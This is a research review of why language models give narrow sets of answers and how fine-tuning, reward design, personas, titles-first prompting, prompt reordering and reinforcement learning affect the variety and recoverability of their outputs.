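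Skobelev and colleagues show that fine-tuning can make a model too varied as well as too narrow. They measure the chance that two answers to the same request match, which is the sum of squared shares in the breadth formula, and divide the model's chance by that of the people or programs it is supposed to imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as they do.

In their mathematics, a small dataset can make a model's answers either less varied than people's or more varied. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so two people agree half the time. Models trained on small samples might learn 70-30 splits, some favoring one answer and some the other. Their average is right, but each model repeats itself 58% of the time. Now suppose people split 90-10 and a model starts at 50-50. Its answers will be too varied until it has learned enough. Both errors shrink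 with more data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's chance of giving matching answers and people's can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model is from its target. At a divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1.

They tested this on four small instruction-tuned models and three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but a small amount of training raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two models started too narrow and two too varied, and all four moved towards the human level.

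A model with a ratio of 1 could be as concentrated as people are but on different answers, which would leave any selection bias in place. The surveys also listed the possible answers in the prompt, so they don't test whether a model can come up with its own options. The programming test does, but it compares the structure of programs rather than their ideas.

### How far the findings fit together

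Much of the disagreement about base models comes from treating their variety as a single quantity, when it depends on the text they are given to continue. A bare sentence could come from a poet, a schoolchild or a physicist, so the continuations vary accordingly. A cheerful offer of help suggests an assistant, and assistants tend to give standard answers. Post-training may make the model answer every request as an assistant would. This could explain why Karouzos and colleagues find a large loss of variety compared with the base model, while Fortier and colleagues find that the base model already favours the same answers.

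Differences in the variety of the examples largely explain the conflicting results on fine-tuning. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), more post-training examples made stories less varied, whereas in Skobelev's surveys more examples brought variety up to the human level. The surveys contained answers from thousands of people, while ordinary post-training data cover a narrower range. Springer and colleagues tested the effect of variety directly by training models on about 200,000 stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics.

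Springer and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models usually wrote less varied ones. This may be because larger models can fit their training examples more closely, including those examples' lack of variety.

It is still disputed whether better training data can prevent the narrowing. Fortier and colleagues suspect that more varied fine-tuning examples won't solve the problem, but they mostly added one metaphor per topic and never tried making the whole dataset more varied. Karouzos and colleagues think that better data can delay the narrowing without changing where it ends, because Think and Instruct finished at similar levels. That is weak evidence, since it comes from only two training lines, one of which began as a copy of the other. The survey results suggest that better data can help, but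 they involve no preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards, and either could narrow the model again.

### Rewarding whole lists and rare answers

If ratings favour familiar text, one remedy is to make training favour rare text. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data methods, describes several attempts. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when selecting training examples, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. In the rater formula, a bonus for unlikely text could offset α, but too large a bonus would reward answers just for being odd.

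Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, change what earns the reward. Their model writes several different answers in one response and earns a point for each correct one, so repeating a favourite gains nothing. They trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, questions with missing information, and short programming tasks. For the medical cases, each set contained three answers:

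| Method | Correct diagnoses per set | First answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, three separate tries | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Ordinary training, one request for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Multi-answer training | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

The trained model found more correct diagnoses with fewer tokens, but its first answer was less accurate. This drop in accuracy seems to come from asking for a list, since the ordinary model lost just as much when it had to give three answers at once (middle row). The trade is probably worth it for a doctor who will check all three answers, but not for someone who reads only the first.

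Programming showed no such drawback, and the share of first answers that were correct rose from 29% to 49%. The gain in variety is less impressive there, because Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their structure differs. In their example, two of the three "different" programs use the same method, turning both numbers into text and comparing the lengths.

A second version also rewards accurate confidence estimates by subtracting the average squared error of the stated confidences from the score. This worked well on the medical cases. On the questions with missing information, the model kept assigning confidences that added up to 100%, even though the right answer was in the set less than 30% of the time. A reviewer could easily assume such a list is complete.

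Sinha and colleagues instead still reward single answers, but divide each reward by how common the answer is. In the earlier puzzle, the reward becomes 1/0.5 = 2 for the common correct answer and 1/0.2 = 5 for the rare one. The logit updates become 0 for the common correct answer, 0.6 for the rare one and −0.6 for the wrong answer. Training settles when the two correct answers each have a probability of 50%.

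They tested this on three kinds of problem with a known set of valid solutions, and measured the share that the trained model found. That share rose from 16% to 44% for working out causes, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing 3D shapes, and from 10% to 61% for finding logical rules. In drug design, the method found 7,371 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for a standard method.

The method relies on an estimate of how common each answer is, which the software makes from a small group of attempts. With groups of four, the model found only 18% of the solutions to the causal problems, barely more than with ordinary training. The software must also detect when two answers are the same, which is easy for molecules but hard for ways to shorten a clinic's waits. Because probabilities end up proportional to rewards, an option with half the reward of the best one still appears half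 as often. That may suit brainstorming better than medical advice.

### Keeping the breadth of pre-training

Springer and colleagues try to separate what a model writes about from how well it writes. During pre-training, they put short tags, such as topic, location and characters, before each passage, so the model learns to write tags and then matching text. The post-training examples also have tags, but the model is trained only on the answers, so its habits in choosing tags stay roughly the same. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, perhaps a setting in Baghdad, and then a story that fits them.

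For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and ordinary fine-tuning. It closed 73% of the gap for the smallest model and 56% for the middle one. At every size, average accuracy on standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. Leaving out the tags during either pre-training or answering removed most of the benefit.

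The method is hard to apply to existing models because someone has to tag the pre-training text with another model and then train from scratch. Springer and colleagues also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the variety would remain after preference training.

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the examples used to fine-tune existing models. For creative writing, they collected answers to each prompt from eight other models and selected a varied subset. They also added random noise to the numbers that represent certain special tokens in the prompt, both in training and in use. This is meant to train the model to give different answers for different noise.

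With Qwen2.5-7B on one set of story prompts, ordinary fine-tuning scored 30.9 for variety and 43.7 for quality, while the full method scored 41.4 and 51.0. Training on the varied examples without noise scored 40.1 for variety but only 41.8 for quality. Most of the extra variety therefore came from the examples, while the noise mainly improved quality. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the noise determines which answer the model gives, and Xu and colleagues concede that their theory doesn't guarantee that the model will use the noise. A prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, which requires no training, reached about the same variety (42.1) but lower quality (42.3).

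The variety also seemed to help in later reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained both versions further on mathematics and code, then gave each 64 attempts per problem. The PRISM version solved more problems in all eight comparisons. It used noise during this training too, so its better starting point may not explain the whole improvement.

PRISM needs a new collection of answers for each new task unless one already exists, and someone has to tune the amount of noise. Xu and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it may not work as well on the much larger models that most people use. PRISM's varied examples also come from other language models, whose most common answers are often the same. If telephone follow-up isn't among the eight models' answers, selecting the most varied of those answers won't add it.

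## How do the first ideas in a list limit the later ones?

Training makes a model more likely to give some answers than others, and a list can narrow further as the model writes it, because each item influences the ones that follow.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, studied this effect in product ideas. They wanted to know why a hundred people's lists cover more ground than lists from a hundred fresh chatbot sessions. Their answer separates two things:

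- **Where each list starts.** Knowledge partitioning gives people different starting points. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might begin with a hiking app that follows migration routes, while a software engineer might begin with a workout game. A model has learned from the writing of millions of such people, but every fresh session draws on the same pooled knowledge.
- **How far each list travels.** Fixation keeps later ideas close to earlier ones, in people and possibly in models too.

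Suppose ten clinic managers each receive an AI-generated list of ideas. If all ten lists start with same-day appointments and then range widely, the starting points need to be more varied. If the lists start with different ideas but each stays close to its first one, the later ideas need to move further from it.

### Why earlier text narrows later text

Deng and colleagues give the example of a list whose first idea is a smart device that tracks progress. Because tracking is now in the text, the model is more likely to add other products that combine sensors with feedback.

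Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the general tendency, mostly in Llama models. They calculated a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely at every step, the branching factor is 4, and if one token is nearly certain, it is close to 1. In tasks from exam questions to story writing, the branching factor usually fell as the text grew longer.

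To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the opening of the model's text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more of its own text. This happened in both base models and post-trained models, so post-training can't be the only cause. Post-training does lower the branching factor throughout the text, typically by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it sometimes lowers it from about 12 to 1.2.

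The number of plausible next tokens can shrink without reducing the range of ideas. After "Offer same-day", for example, only a few words make sense, but many may be plausible again at the next item. Testing whether the range of ideas narrows requires comparing whole lists.

### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

For their first study, Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people online and excluded 22 who had spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, since they might have been getting outside help. They ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions to match the remaining 99 people. In each session, the person or GPT-4o proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas still available.

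Deng and colleagues avoided embeddings as their main measure because of the problem with style described earlier. Two people's suggestions about eating more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while GPT-4o's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71. Instead, they gave each idea one label for each of three features:

- industry context, with nine categories such as strength or recovery
- psychological need, with nine categories such as convenience or fun
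- product form, with ten categories such as wearables or apps

A portable dumbbell set for holidays counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The 28 categories fall into three groups of 9, 9 and 10, which gives 810 possible combinations.

The people's 990 ideas covered 208 combinations of categories, and GPT-4o's covered 89. The difference in individual categories was much smaller, 28 to 23, so GPT-4o used most of the categories but kept combining them in the same ways. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 added only eight combinations, and at 2.0 much of the text was garbled.

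Deng and colleagues repeatedly drew ten people or ten sessions at random and compared only their first ideas. Those from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, and those from ten sessions covered 8.7.

To measure fixation, researchers counted how many different categories each list had covered after each idea, then fitted a straight line to the counts. The slope of that line is the list's exploration rate. It can't exceed 3, because ideas are categorized by three features and a new idea can add at most one new category for each. The average rate was 1.02 for both people and GPT-4o, so by this measure a GPT-4o session was no more fixated than a person.

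Deng and colleagues conclude that the models' main disadvantage is where they start. That is probably right, but the exploration rate only measures how many new categories a list reaches, not whether other lists reach the same ones. GPT-4o's sessions could start in the same categories and then move on to the same new ones, which would reduce the total number of distinct categories across sessions without lowering any session's rate.

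### Earlier ideas can also add variety

A list can have a low exploration rate even if its earlier ideas don't limit the later ones. A model that drew each idea independently would also add fewer and fewer new categories, because it would keep repeating the most likely ones.

The first idea in a list covers three categories. If each later idea adds 1.02 new ones, a list of ten covers roughly 3 + 9 × 1.02 = 12. Ten first ideas from separate GPT-4o sessions cover only 8.7, so by this estimate GPT-4o produces more variety by continuing one conversation than by starting ten new ones. The opposite is true for people, as ten people's first ideas cover 14.3 categories and one person's ten ideas cover about 12.

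Earlier ideas seem to discourage a model from repeating them exactly, especially when each request asks for a new idea, but they may also encourage similar ideas, such as a smart jump rope after a smart kettlebell. The exploration rate measures only the net result of these two effects. Changing the text that precedes the later ideas, as Deng and colleagues did with their two remedies, gives better evidence of fixation.

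### The gap in newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated the study with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol, which they ran at low reasoning effort:

| Source | Categories in ten first ideas | Exploration rate | Combinations in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 1.02 | 208 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 1.02 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1 | 0.90 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2 | 0.99 | 68 |

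GPT-5.6 Sol opened nearly every session with the same kind of product. Its first ideas covered 4.2 categories, while ten identical ones would cover three. Its gap from people is almost twice GPT-4o's. Gemini's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's, but it explored less in the rest of each list. The two newer models have similar totals for different reasons, which a single diversity score would not show.

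Deng and colleagues suggest that the starting-point problem is growing as models advance, perhaps because post-training increasingly rewards reliability. The evidence for a trend is weak, since only one of the two newer models got worse at starting points.

### Giving each session a different persona

If every session starts from the same pooled knowledge, one remedy is to give each one a different point of view. Deng and colleagues told GPT-4o to generate all ten ideas as a given persona. They compared two sets of 99 personas. The creative set contained well-known people in the fitness business, such as the founder of Lululemon. The ordinary set was drawn at random from a public collection of over 200,000 invented people, and included a retired pyrotechnician, a dairy farmer and a casting director.

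The ordinary personas led to more varied ideas than the creative ones. Their ideas covered 208 combinations, the same number as the people's ideas, while the creative personas' ideas covered 164. In groups of ten, first ideas covered 14.1 categories with ordinary personas and 12.3 with creative ones. Deng and colleagues had predicted this because texts often mention famous founders together, so their names may lead the model to similar ideas. In their account, a persona only moves the model's starting point, so it doesn't matter whether a dairy farmer, for example, would be good at inventing fitness products.

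The drawback of ordinary personas is less exploration within each list, as the exploration rate fell from 1.02 to 0.88. The persona stays in the text throughout the session, so it influences the tenth idea as well as the first. Creative personas had no clear effect on the rate in GPT-4o, but they lowered it about as much as ordinary ones in GPT-5.6 Sol. The advantage of ordinary personas also shrank in that model, to 198 combinations against 172.

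*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in tests of five models on 81 design tasks. The researchers added an adjective to each task that was either typical of the subject or surprising. Surprising adjectives made the ideas more novel but less varied. Apparently, a fixed cue can lead a model to unusual ideas and then limit it to similar ones.

For the clinic manager, this suggests using several personas in separate sessions. A session with a receptionist persona and another with an accountant persona might start from different measures. Using only the receptionist persona could well produce a narrower list than using no persona.

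### Writing the titles first

The second remedy targets fixation directly by having the model list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then write a sentence about each. Deng and colleagues adapted this from earlier work and call it chain-of-thought prompting, a general name for asking a model to work through intermediate steps. They expected it to help because short titles leave less text to influence later ideas, and because the instruction to differ pushes the model away from the typical answers that raters may have rewarded.

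In Study 2, they tried this with GPT-4o, with GPT-4o using ordinary personas, and with people. They compared 83 lists of each kind, so the totals for the original method are slightly lower than before:

| Source | Combinations, one idea at a time | Combinations, titles first | Exploration rate, one at a time | Exploration rate, titles first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 152 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
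| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 190 | 240 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| People | 196 | 184 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Writing titles first greatly increased the variety of GPT-4o's ideas, but not to the human level. Adding personas as well raised it above that level, with 22% more combinations than people produced one idea at a time. The two gains overlapped very little. Personas alone added 105 combinations and titles alone added 67, and the total with both was 240, compared with 257 if the gains had simply added up.

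The combined version was also the most diverse model condition for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 274 and 263 combinations, respectively, from the full set of 99 sessions for each model. GPT-4o's exploration rate with both remedies was still only about a third of the maximum.

The titles-first method has the model write all ten ideas in one reply, start with short titles and revise them. To test revision alone, Deng and colleagues took ten full ideas that GPT-4o had written one at a time and asked it to make them bolder and more different. This raised the total from 85 to 103 combinations, about a quarter of the gain from the whole method. With personas, revision raised the total from 190 to 203, again about a quarter of the gain.

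Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning the list before developing any one idea. This is the study's best evidence that detailed early ideas limit later ones. But no version had the model write ten ideas in a single reply without short titles or revision, so the study can't separate the benefit of titles from that of writing everything at once. The persona version also asked the model to consider what the persona would value, which may have helped.

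The method also affects how varied the first ideas are, but not consistently. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of categories covered by ten first ideas rose from 4.2 to 8.3, while with Gemini it fell from 9.1 to 7.1. After a round of revision, the first item on the list may no longer be the idea that came first, so it is weaker evidence of where the session started.

### The same instruction given to people

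Deng and colleagues also tested writing titles first on people, to see whether it helps anyone who tries it or only corrects a weakness of models. They believe nobody had done this before. Participants wrote ten short summaries on one page, then revised and expanded them on the next. They produced 184 combinations in total, slightly fewer than the 196 from people who worked one idea at a time. In repeated samples of ten people, the number of combinations did not differ reliably, and the exploration rate hardly changed.

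Deng and colleagues suggest that people can't easily abandon a line of thought on instruction. They cite experiments in which telling people not to think of a white bear made them think of one. That may be part of the explanation, but the people and the model were also given different tasks. People had to expand each summary to at least 75 characters while revising it, and could just add detail to any idea that already felt unique. The model's instructions didn't include that option. Paid volunteers may also have put little effort into rewriting ten ideas they had just finished. This exercise didn't help these people, but the result doesn't show that people in general can't overcome fixation by revising their ideas.

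People can also become fixated on a model's ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that reading a model's typical suggestions makes it harder for people to recall alternatives. If so, the clinic manager should write down her own ideas before asking for a list.

### The order in which people and models list options

Asking people to think up fitness products may exaggerate how much their first ideas differ. Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022), in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, gave 477 people everyday problems, such as a friend who arrives at a concert without his ticket, and asked for six or eight possible actions in order. Different people gave similar first options, and their answers diverged further down the list. People also rated their own first options highest, and their ratings fell steadily from there.

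This seems to conflict with the varied first ideas in the fitness study, but the tasks differ. A practical problem often has an obvious good response that most people think of at once, whereas a request for a new product doesn't. If people's knowledge affects their ideas only after they have listed the obvious ones, comparing first ideas will miss its effect. For example, a clinic's receptionist and accountant might both suggest same-day appointments first and differ only from the third item onwards. The falling ratings also show that a longer or more varied list may contain worse options.

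*Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* (Dracheva and Phillips, 2024) compared how people and models moved through such options. People moved fairly steadily from one group of similar options to the next. GPT-3 often went back to earlier groups. GPT-4 went back less often than people did and spent less time in each group.

A list can change subject at every item and still cover a narrow range of ideas, so GPT-4's short stays on each subject don't rule out fixation. A model might suggest one scheduling measure, one staffing measure and one telephone measure, each the most familiar of its kind. A person might list three scheduling measures before moving on, which looks more repetitive, but the third could be a less obvious option that the model never reaches.

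*Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space* (Dracheva and Phillips, 2025), a later study of 127 people, found that people mostly listed options similar to the one before, with occasional large jumps to very different ones. Animals search in a similar way for food that grows in patches. Larger jumps tended to follow slightly longer pauses. People also slowed down the longer they listed similar options, perhaps because they were running out of them.

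*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contrary to what GPT-4's short stays suggest, people took larger steps between animals and covered a wider range than any of these newer models. Some temperature settings matched people on one measure, but none matched them on all three of the study's measures.

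Part of that gap may come from the study's design. To make the lists more varied, Paris-Colombo and colleagues had the models play people with 30 different occupations. In the fitness study, ordinary personas made lists differ more from one another but reduced the variety within each list, which is what the animal study measured. A fair test would also include models without personas.

### How far the fitness results carry over

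Both of Deng and colleagues' studies used a single request, for fitness products. In the *IDEAFix* tests, Carichon and colleagues found that models' ideas for products were more novel but less varied than their ideas for procedures, and that their ideas for services were the most conventional. Cutting a clinic's waiting times is closer to a service or a procedure than to a product, so the size of the gap could be quite different.

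Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the categories for sorting the ideas, the researchers revised them, and GPT-4o labelled every idea, including its own. When Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled the ideas, it chose the same label 77% of the time. Each combination consists of three labels, so if the disagreements were independent, the two models would assign the same combination to only about 45% of ideas (0.77³). The exact totals therefore depend on which model labels the ideas. For example, the people's total rose from 208 to 224 with Gemini's labels.

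The order of the conditions is more reliable. The model with no remedy came last under both labellers, and using personas and titles together produced the most combinations. Among the model conditions, the model with no remedy also scored lowest on two embedding measures, and the combined method scored highest. But on one of those measures, people's ideas were still more diverse than those from the combined method, so the claim that models can surpass people depends on the measure.

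Deng and colleagues didn't test whether the extra ideas were useful or feasible. A list written from a retired pyrotechnician's point of view may well contain new combinations, but a company would still have to find out whether anyone wants the products.

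## Can a model still produce the options it leaves out?

When a model gives a narrow set of answers, it may have lost the ability to produce the missing options, or it may still be able to produce them but rarely do so. The clinic manager can get telephone follow-up by changing her request if the model only rarely suggests it, but she needs another source if the model can no longer produce it.

To separate the two, Hou and Tang used puzzles and planning problems for which a program can list every solution. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from four developers.

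### One puzzle with two answers

In one of their puzzles, Arnold, Eric and Peter live in a row of three houses. One is Danish, one British and one Swedish, and their favourite sports are basketball, tennis and soccer. There are four clues:

- Eric has the second house.
- The Dane lives somewhere to Arnold's right.
- The Briton lives somewhere to the right of the tennis fan.
- The Briton doesn't live in the third house.

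The Briton needs a neighbour on the left and can't be in the third house, so he is Eric, in the second. That puts the tennis fan in the first house. Arnold also lives in the first house because he needs someone to his right, which leaves Peter, the Dane, in the third. Either Eric or Peter could be the soccer lover under these clues. The prompt explicitly allows the model to give any arrangement that satisfies them.

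Hou and Tang put this puzzle to each model in four ways:

1. With the original prompt, all six models mostly gave soccer to Peter.
2. With an added clue that the basketball fan lives in the third house, only the other arrangement fits, and the models produced it.
3. The original prompt lists the sports as basketball, tennis, soccer. Someone who fills the houses from left to right and tries the sports in that order will give Eric basketball, which leaves soccer for Peter. When Hou and Tang reversed the lists, soccer came first and the models' answers moved to Eric.
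4. When they shuffled the lists and clues afresh for each request, the answers split between the two arrangements.

In the second step, which measures cued recoverability, the models could still produce the arrangement they had rarely given. The last two steps suggest that the order of the prompt had determined which arrangement the models gave.

### Rarely given but easy to recover

The full study used 48 house puzzles with two to four solutions and 72 symbolic puzzles, which involve matching five entities to five values and have two, four or six solutions. On both, every model concentrated on a default answer. On the symbolic puzzles, the default's share of valid answers was 21 to 47 percentage points higher than random choice would produce, and on the house puzzles it was 24 to 42 points higher.

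Depending on the pair, two models had the same default on 63% to 91% of the symbolic puzzles and 66% to 95% of the house puzzles. If one of the two had chosen at random, they would have matched on about 30% of the symbolic puzzles and 39% of the house puzzles. Asking a second model would therefore often have produced the same arrangement.

To test whether models could still produce solutions they rarely gave, Hou and Tang cued each solution with the smallest set of added facts that left it as the only one. They ranked the solutions by the order in which a simple search would reach them. On symbolic puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave the last-ranked solution in only 4% to 10% of their answers without cues, compared with 17% if all six were equally common. With cues, the same models produced it 95% to 100% of the time. Two models added later answered all 2,304 cued requests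 correctly. On the house puzzles, cues for other solutions worked about as often as cues for the default.

Reordering the prompt also brought out the other solutions, without adding any facts. Cues do add facts, so a model given a cue may just be solving a simpler puzzle. In puzzles with six solutions, half of the target solutions needed two or three added facts. Asking for a different solution brought out the others too. By the second answer in a conversation, the four models tested this way had covered 56% to 75% of the solutions on average, more than they covered in two separate requests.

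One model, OLMo, could still produce the alternatives after an answer had appeared earlier in the conversation. It was 15 to 33 points more likely to repeat that answer, but when it was cued to give the other solutions, its success rate changed by less than one point.

### Which answer becomes the default?

Hou and Tang explain this by proposing that the models behave as if they searched in a fixed order and stopped at the first solution. A small staff rota can show which order, but the house puzzle can't, because most plausible orders lead to the same arrangement.

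Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal must each cover the clinic's reception for one day. Ann can work Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, Bea can work Tuesday or Wednesday, and Cal can work Monday or Tuesday. A search in name order puts Ann on Monday and tries Bea on Tuesday, but that leaves only Wednesday, which Cal can't work, so it moves Bea to Wednesday and gives Cal Tuesday. A search that starts with whoever has the fewest possible days puts Bea on Tuesday, Cal on Monday and Ann on Wednesday. Both rotas are valid, but a model that always used one of these searches would never offer the other rota.

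On the symbolic puzzles, the models' answers matched the fewest-candidates rule better than name order. Hou and Tang confirmed this on 48 new puzzles, each in four versions, after writing down each rule's predictions. Where the predictions differed, the share of answers matching the fewest-candidates rule was 26 to 45 percentage points higher than the share matching name order. Across all versions, the fewest-candidates rule correctly predicted the most common answer 63% to 69% of the time, compared with 19% to 35% for name order and about 21% for a random guess.

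Experiments that changed the order give stronger evidence than these matches. On the symbolic puzzles, reversing the order in which the prompt introduced the values moved answers towards the newly predicted solution by 38 to 42 points. Reversing the order of the excluded values moved answers by only 4 to 7 points. A search would produce this difference because it stops at the first value that works but has to check every exclusion, whatever their order. When the prompt specified a search order, the share of answers giving that order's first solution rose by 39 to 91 points.

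The rule only partly describes the models' answers. A mix of eight search procedures accounts for 52% to 80% of them, depending on the model, and the rest look like random choices. The rule also doesn't show what happens inside the model. Hou and Tang did examine when a model commits to its answer, by cutting its written reasoning at various points and generating 16 continuations from each cut. The default wasn't fixed from the first word. Typically, the model had to write 40% to 80% of its reasoning before 90% of the continuations ended in the original answer. That share rose noticeably when the model first tried out an assignment, as in "Suppose E4 = V2".

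### Changing the order brings out other answers

If the order decides the default, then a new order for each request should make the answers more varied. Hou and Tang tried this in two ways. One was to shuffle the presentation and translate the answers back to the original labels. The other was to write a random search order into the prompt. They compared both with more obvious ways of asking for variety, using breadth, the effective share of valid solutions that the model produces:

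| Change to the request | Breadth on symbolic puzzles | Breadth on house puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled presentation | +28 to +43 points | +13 to +31 points |
| Random search order | +26 to +49 points | +11 to +44 points |
| Asking for a random choice among solutions | −3 to +2 points | +1 to +5 points |
| Raising the temperature by 0.25 | +2 to +7 points | up to +9 points |

For example, on puzzles with six solutions, shuffling raised the breadth of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 41% to 77%, equivalent to going from 2.5 equally common solutions to 4.6. The share of valid answers fell from 98% to 97%. Across both kinds of puzzle, the two order methods increased breadth without an unacceptable loss of validity in 21 of 22 tests.

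Asking for a random choice probably fails because it doesn't change the order, so the model still reaches the same solution first. Raising the temperature soon causes errors, and an increase of 0.5 left two of the three main models with almost no valid answers. Asking a model to list every solution and then pick one broadened the answers of two models but narrowed those of the third, and it lowered OLMo's validity by 20 points. Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers with probabilities, added less breadth than shuffling on the symbolic puzzles. On the house puzzles, the difference between the two methods was unclear for two of the four models.

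### Where shuffling fails

Hou and Tang asked six models to find a meeting time that suited everyone, and five favoured the earliest free slot. Shuffling the order of the participants, busy periods and days in the prompt made no model's answers more varied. This is unsurprising, because reordering doesn't change which slot is earliest.

Telling the models to try the possible times in a random order raised breadth by 14 to 53 points, but four models then made too many errors by the study's standard, with valid answers falling by about 5 to 10 points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use. Gemma gained the most breadth, 53 points, and lost 6 points in validity, which is a good trade for someone with software that rejects impossible times.

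Results on two other planning tasks were mixed. Shuffling made graph-colouring answers more varied in all six models, but for two of them the study couldn't rule out a serious loss of validity. Shuffling also worked for the three models that could plan trips reliably enough to test. The original wording of the trip problems contained an accidental hint, because it listed each pair of connected cities in the order of the published answer. Keeping that wording made models 10 to 12 points more likely to give the published itinerary. A user could easily introduce the same kind of bias by typing a list in the order she already has in mind.

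All of these tasks have two to six known solutions, so the results may not carry over to open-ended requests. Nobody knows which order, if any, leads a model to suggest same-day appointments first. The manager's request contains no list of measures to shuffle, and she can't write a clue that singles out a measure she has never heard of. She can only rule out the measures she knows and see what the model suggests next.

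### Three meanings of "lost"

Reinforcement learning did not make solutions unrecoverable in Hou and Tang's one comparison of training stages. Olmo 3 7B Think produced the cued solution in more than 99% of requests after fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning does make a model lose answers, but they use a different test. An answer can be "lost" in at least three senses:

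- It rarely appears when someone makes the request once.
- It doesn't appear in a large number of attempts at the same request.
- It doesn't appear even when added facts rule out everything else.

Most of the debate about reinforcement learning concerns the second sense. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

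chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, shows what a model can reach when k is large, while pass@1 shows how reliable it is. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training that raises pass@1 but not pass@k has only shifted probability among answers the model could already give. If the trained model solves problems that the original can't solve in the same number of attempts, it has gained something new.

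### Does reinforcement learning reduce what a model can reach?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the debate by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

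Lucky guesses explain little of this on one set of problems. A model with many attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The original model had solved 25 such problems in that set, and it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Raising the trained model's temperature until its text was as unpredictable as the original model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, however, let it solve more problems than before.

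Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that the loss is concentrated in problems the original model rarely solves. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on a hard mathematics test rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while its pass@256 hardly changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%. That overall pass@256 score concealed a 39-point fall on problems that the original model solved in fewer than 10% of single attempts but had a good chance of solving in 256 attempts.

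Zhou's explanation is that the rare successes never appear in training. In this experiment, the model attempted each problem in groups of eight tries. If 1% of attempts succeed, 92% of these groups contain no success and so provide no signal in favour of the right approach. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model and may make that approach even rarer. When Zhou trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour on problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts, the loss disappeared and pass@1 rose further, to 29.0%. The evidence covers only one family of models and two mathematics tests.

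Reinforcement learning can also expand the set of problems a model can solve. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The starting model had already been fine-tuned, and the gap between the two versions was still shrinking as the number of attempts grew, but it is hard to call this a loss of coverage. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes a similar disagreement in earlier work. One count found that at most 1% of problems on two mathematics tests were solvable only by the trained model, while another group reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

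### Suppressed or forgotten?

An answer that doesn't appear in 256 attempts may still be recoverable. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that fine-tuning often suppresses alternatives without erasing them. They attribute the suppression to training examples that show one of several reasonable next steps but give no reason for choosing it.

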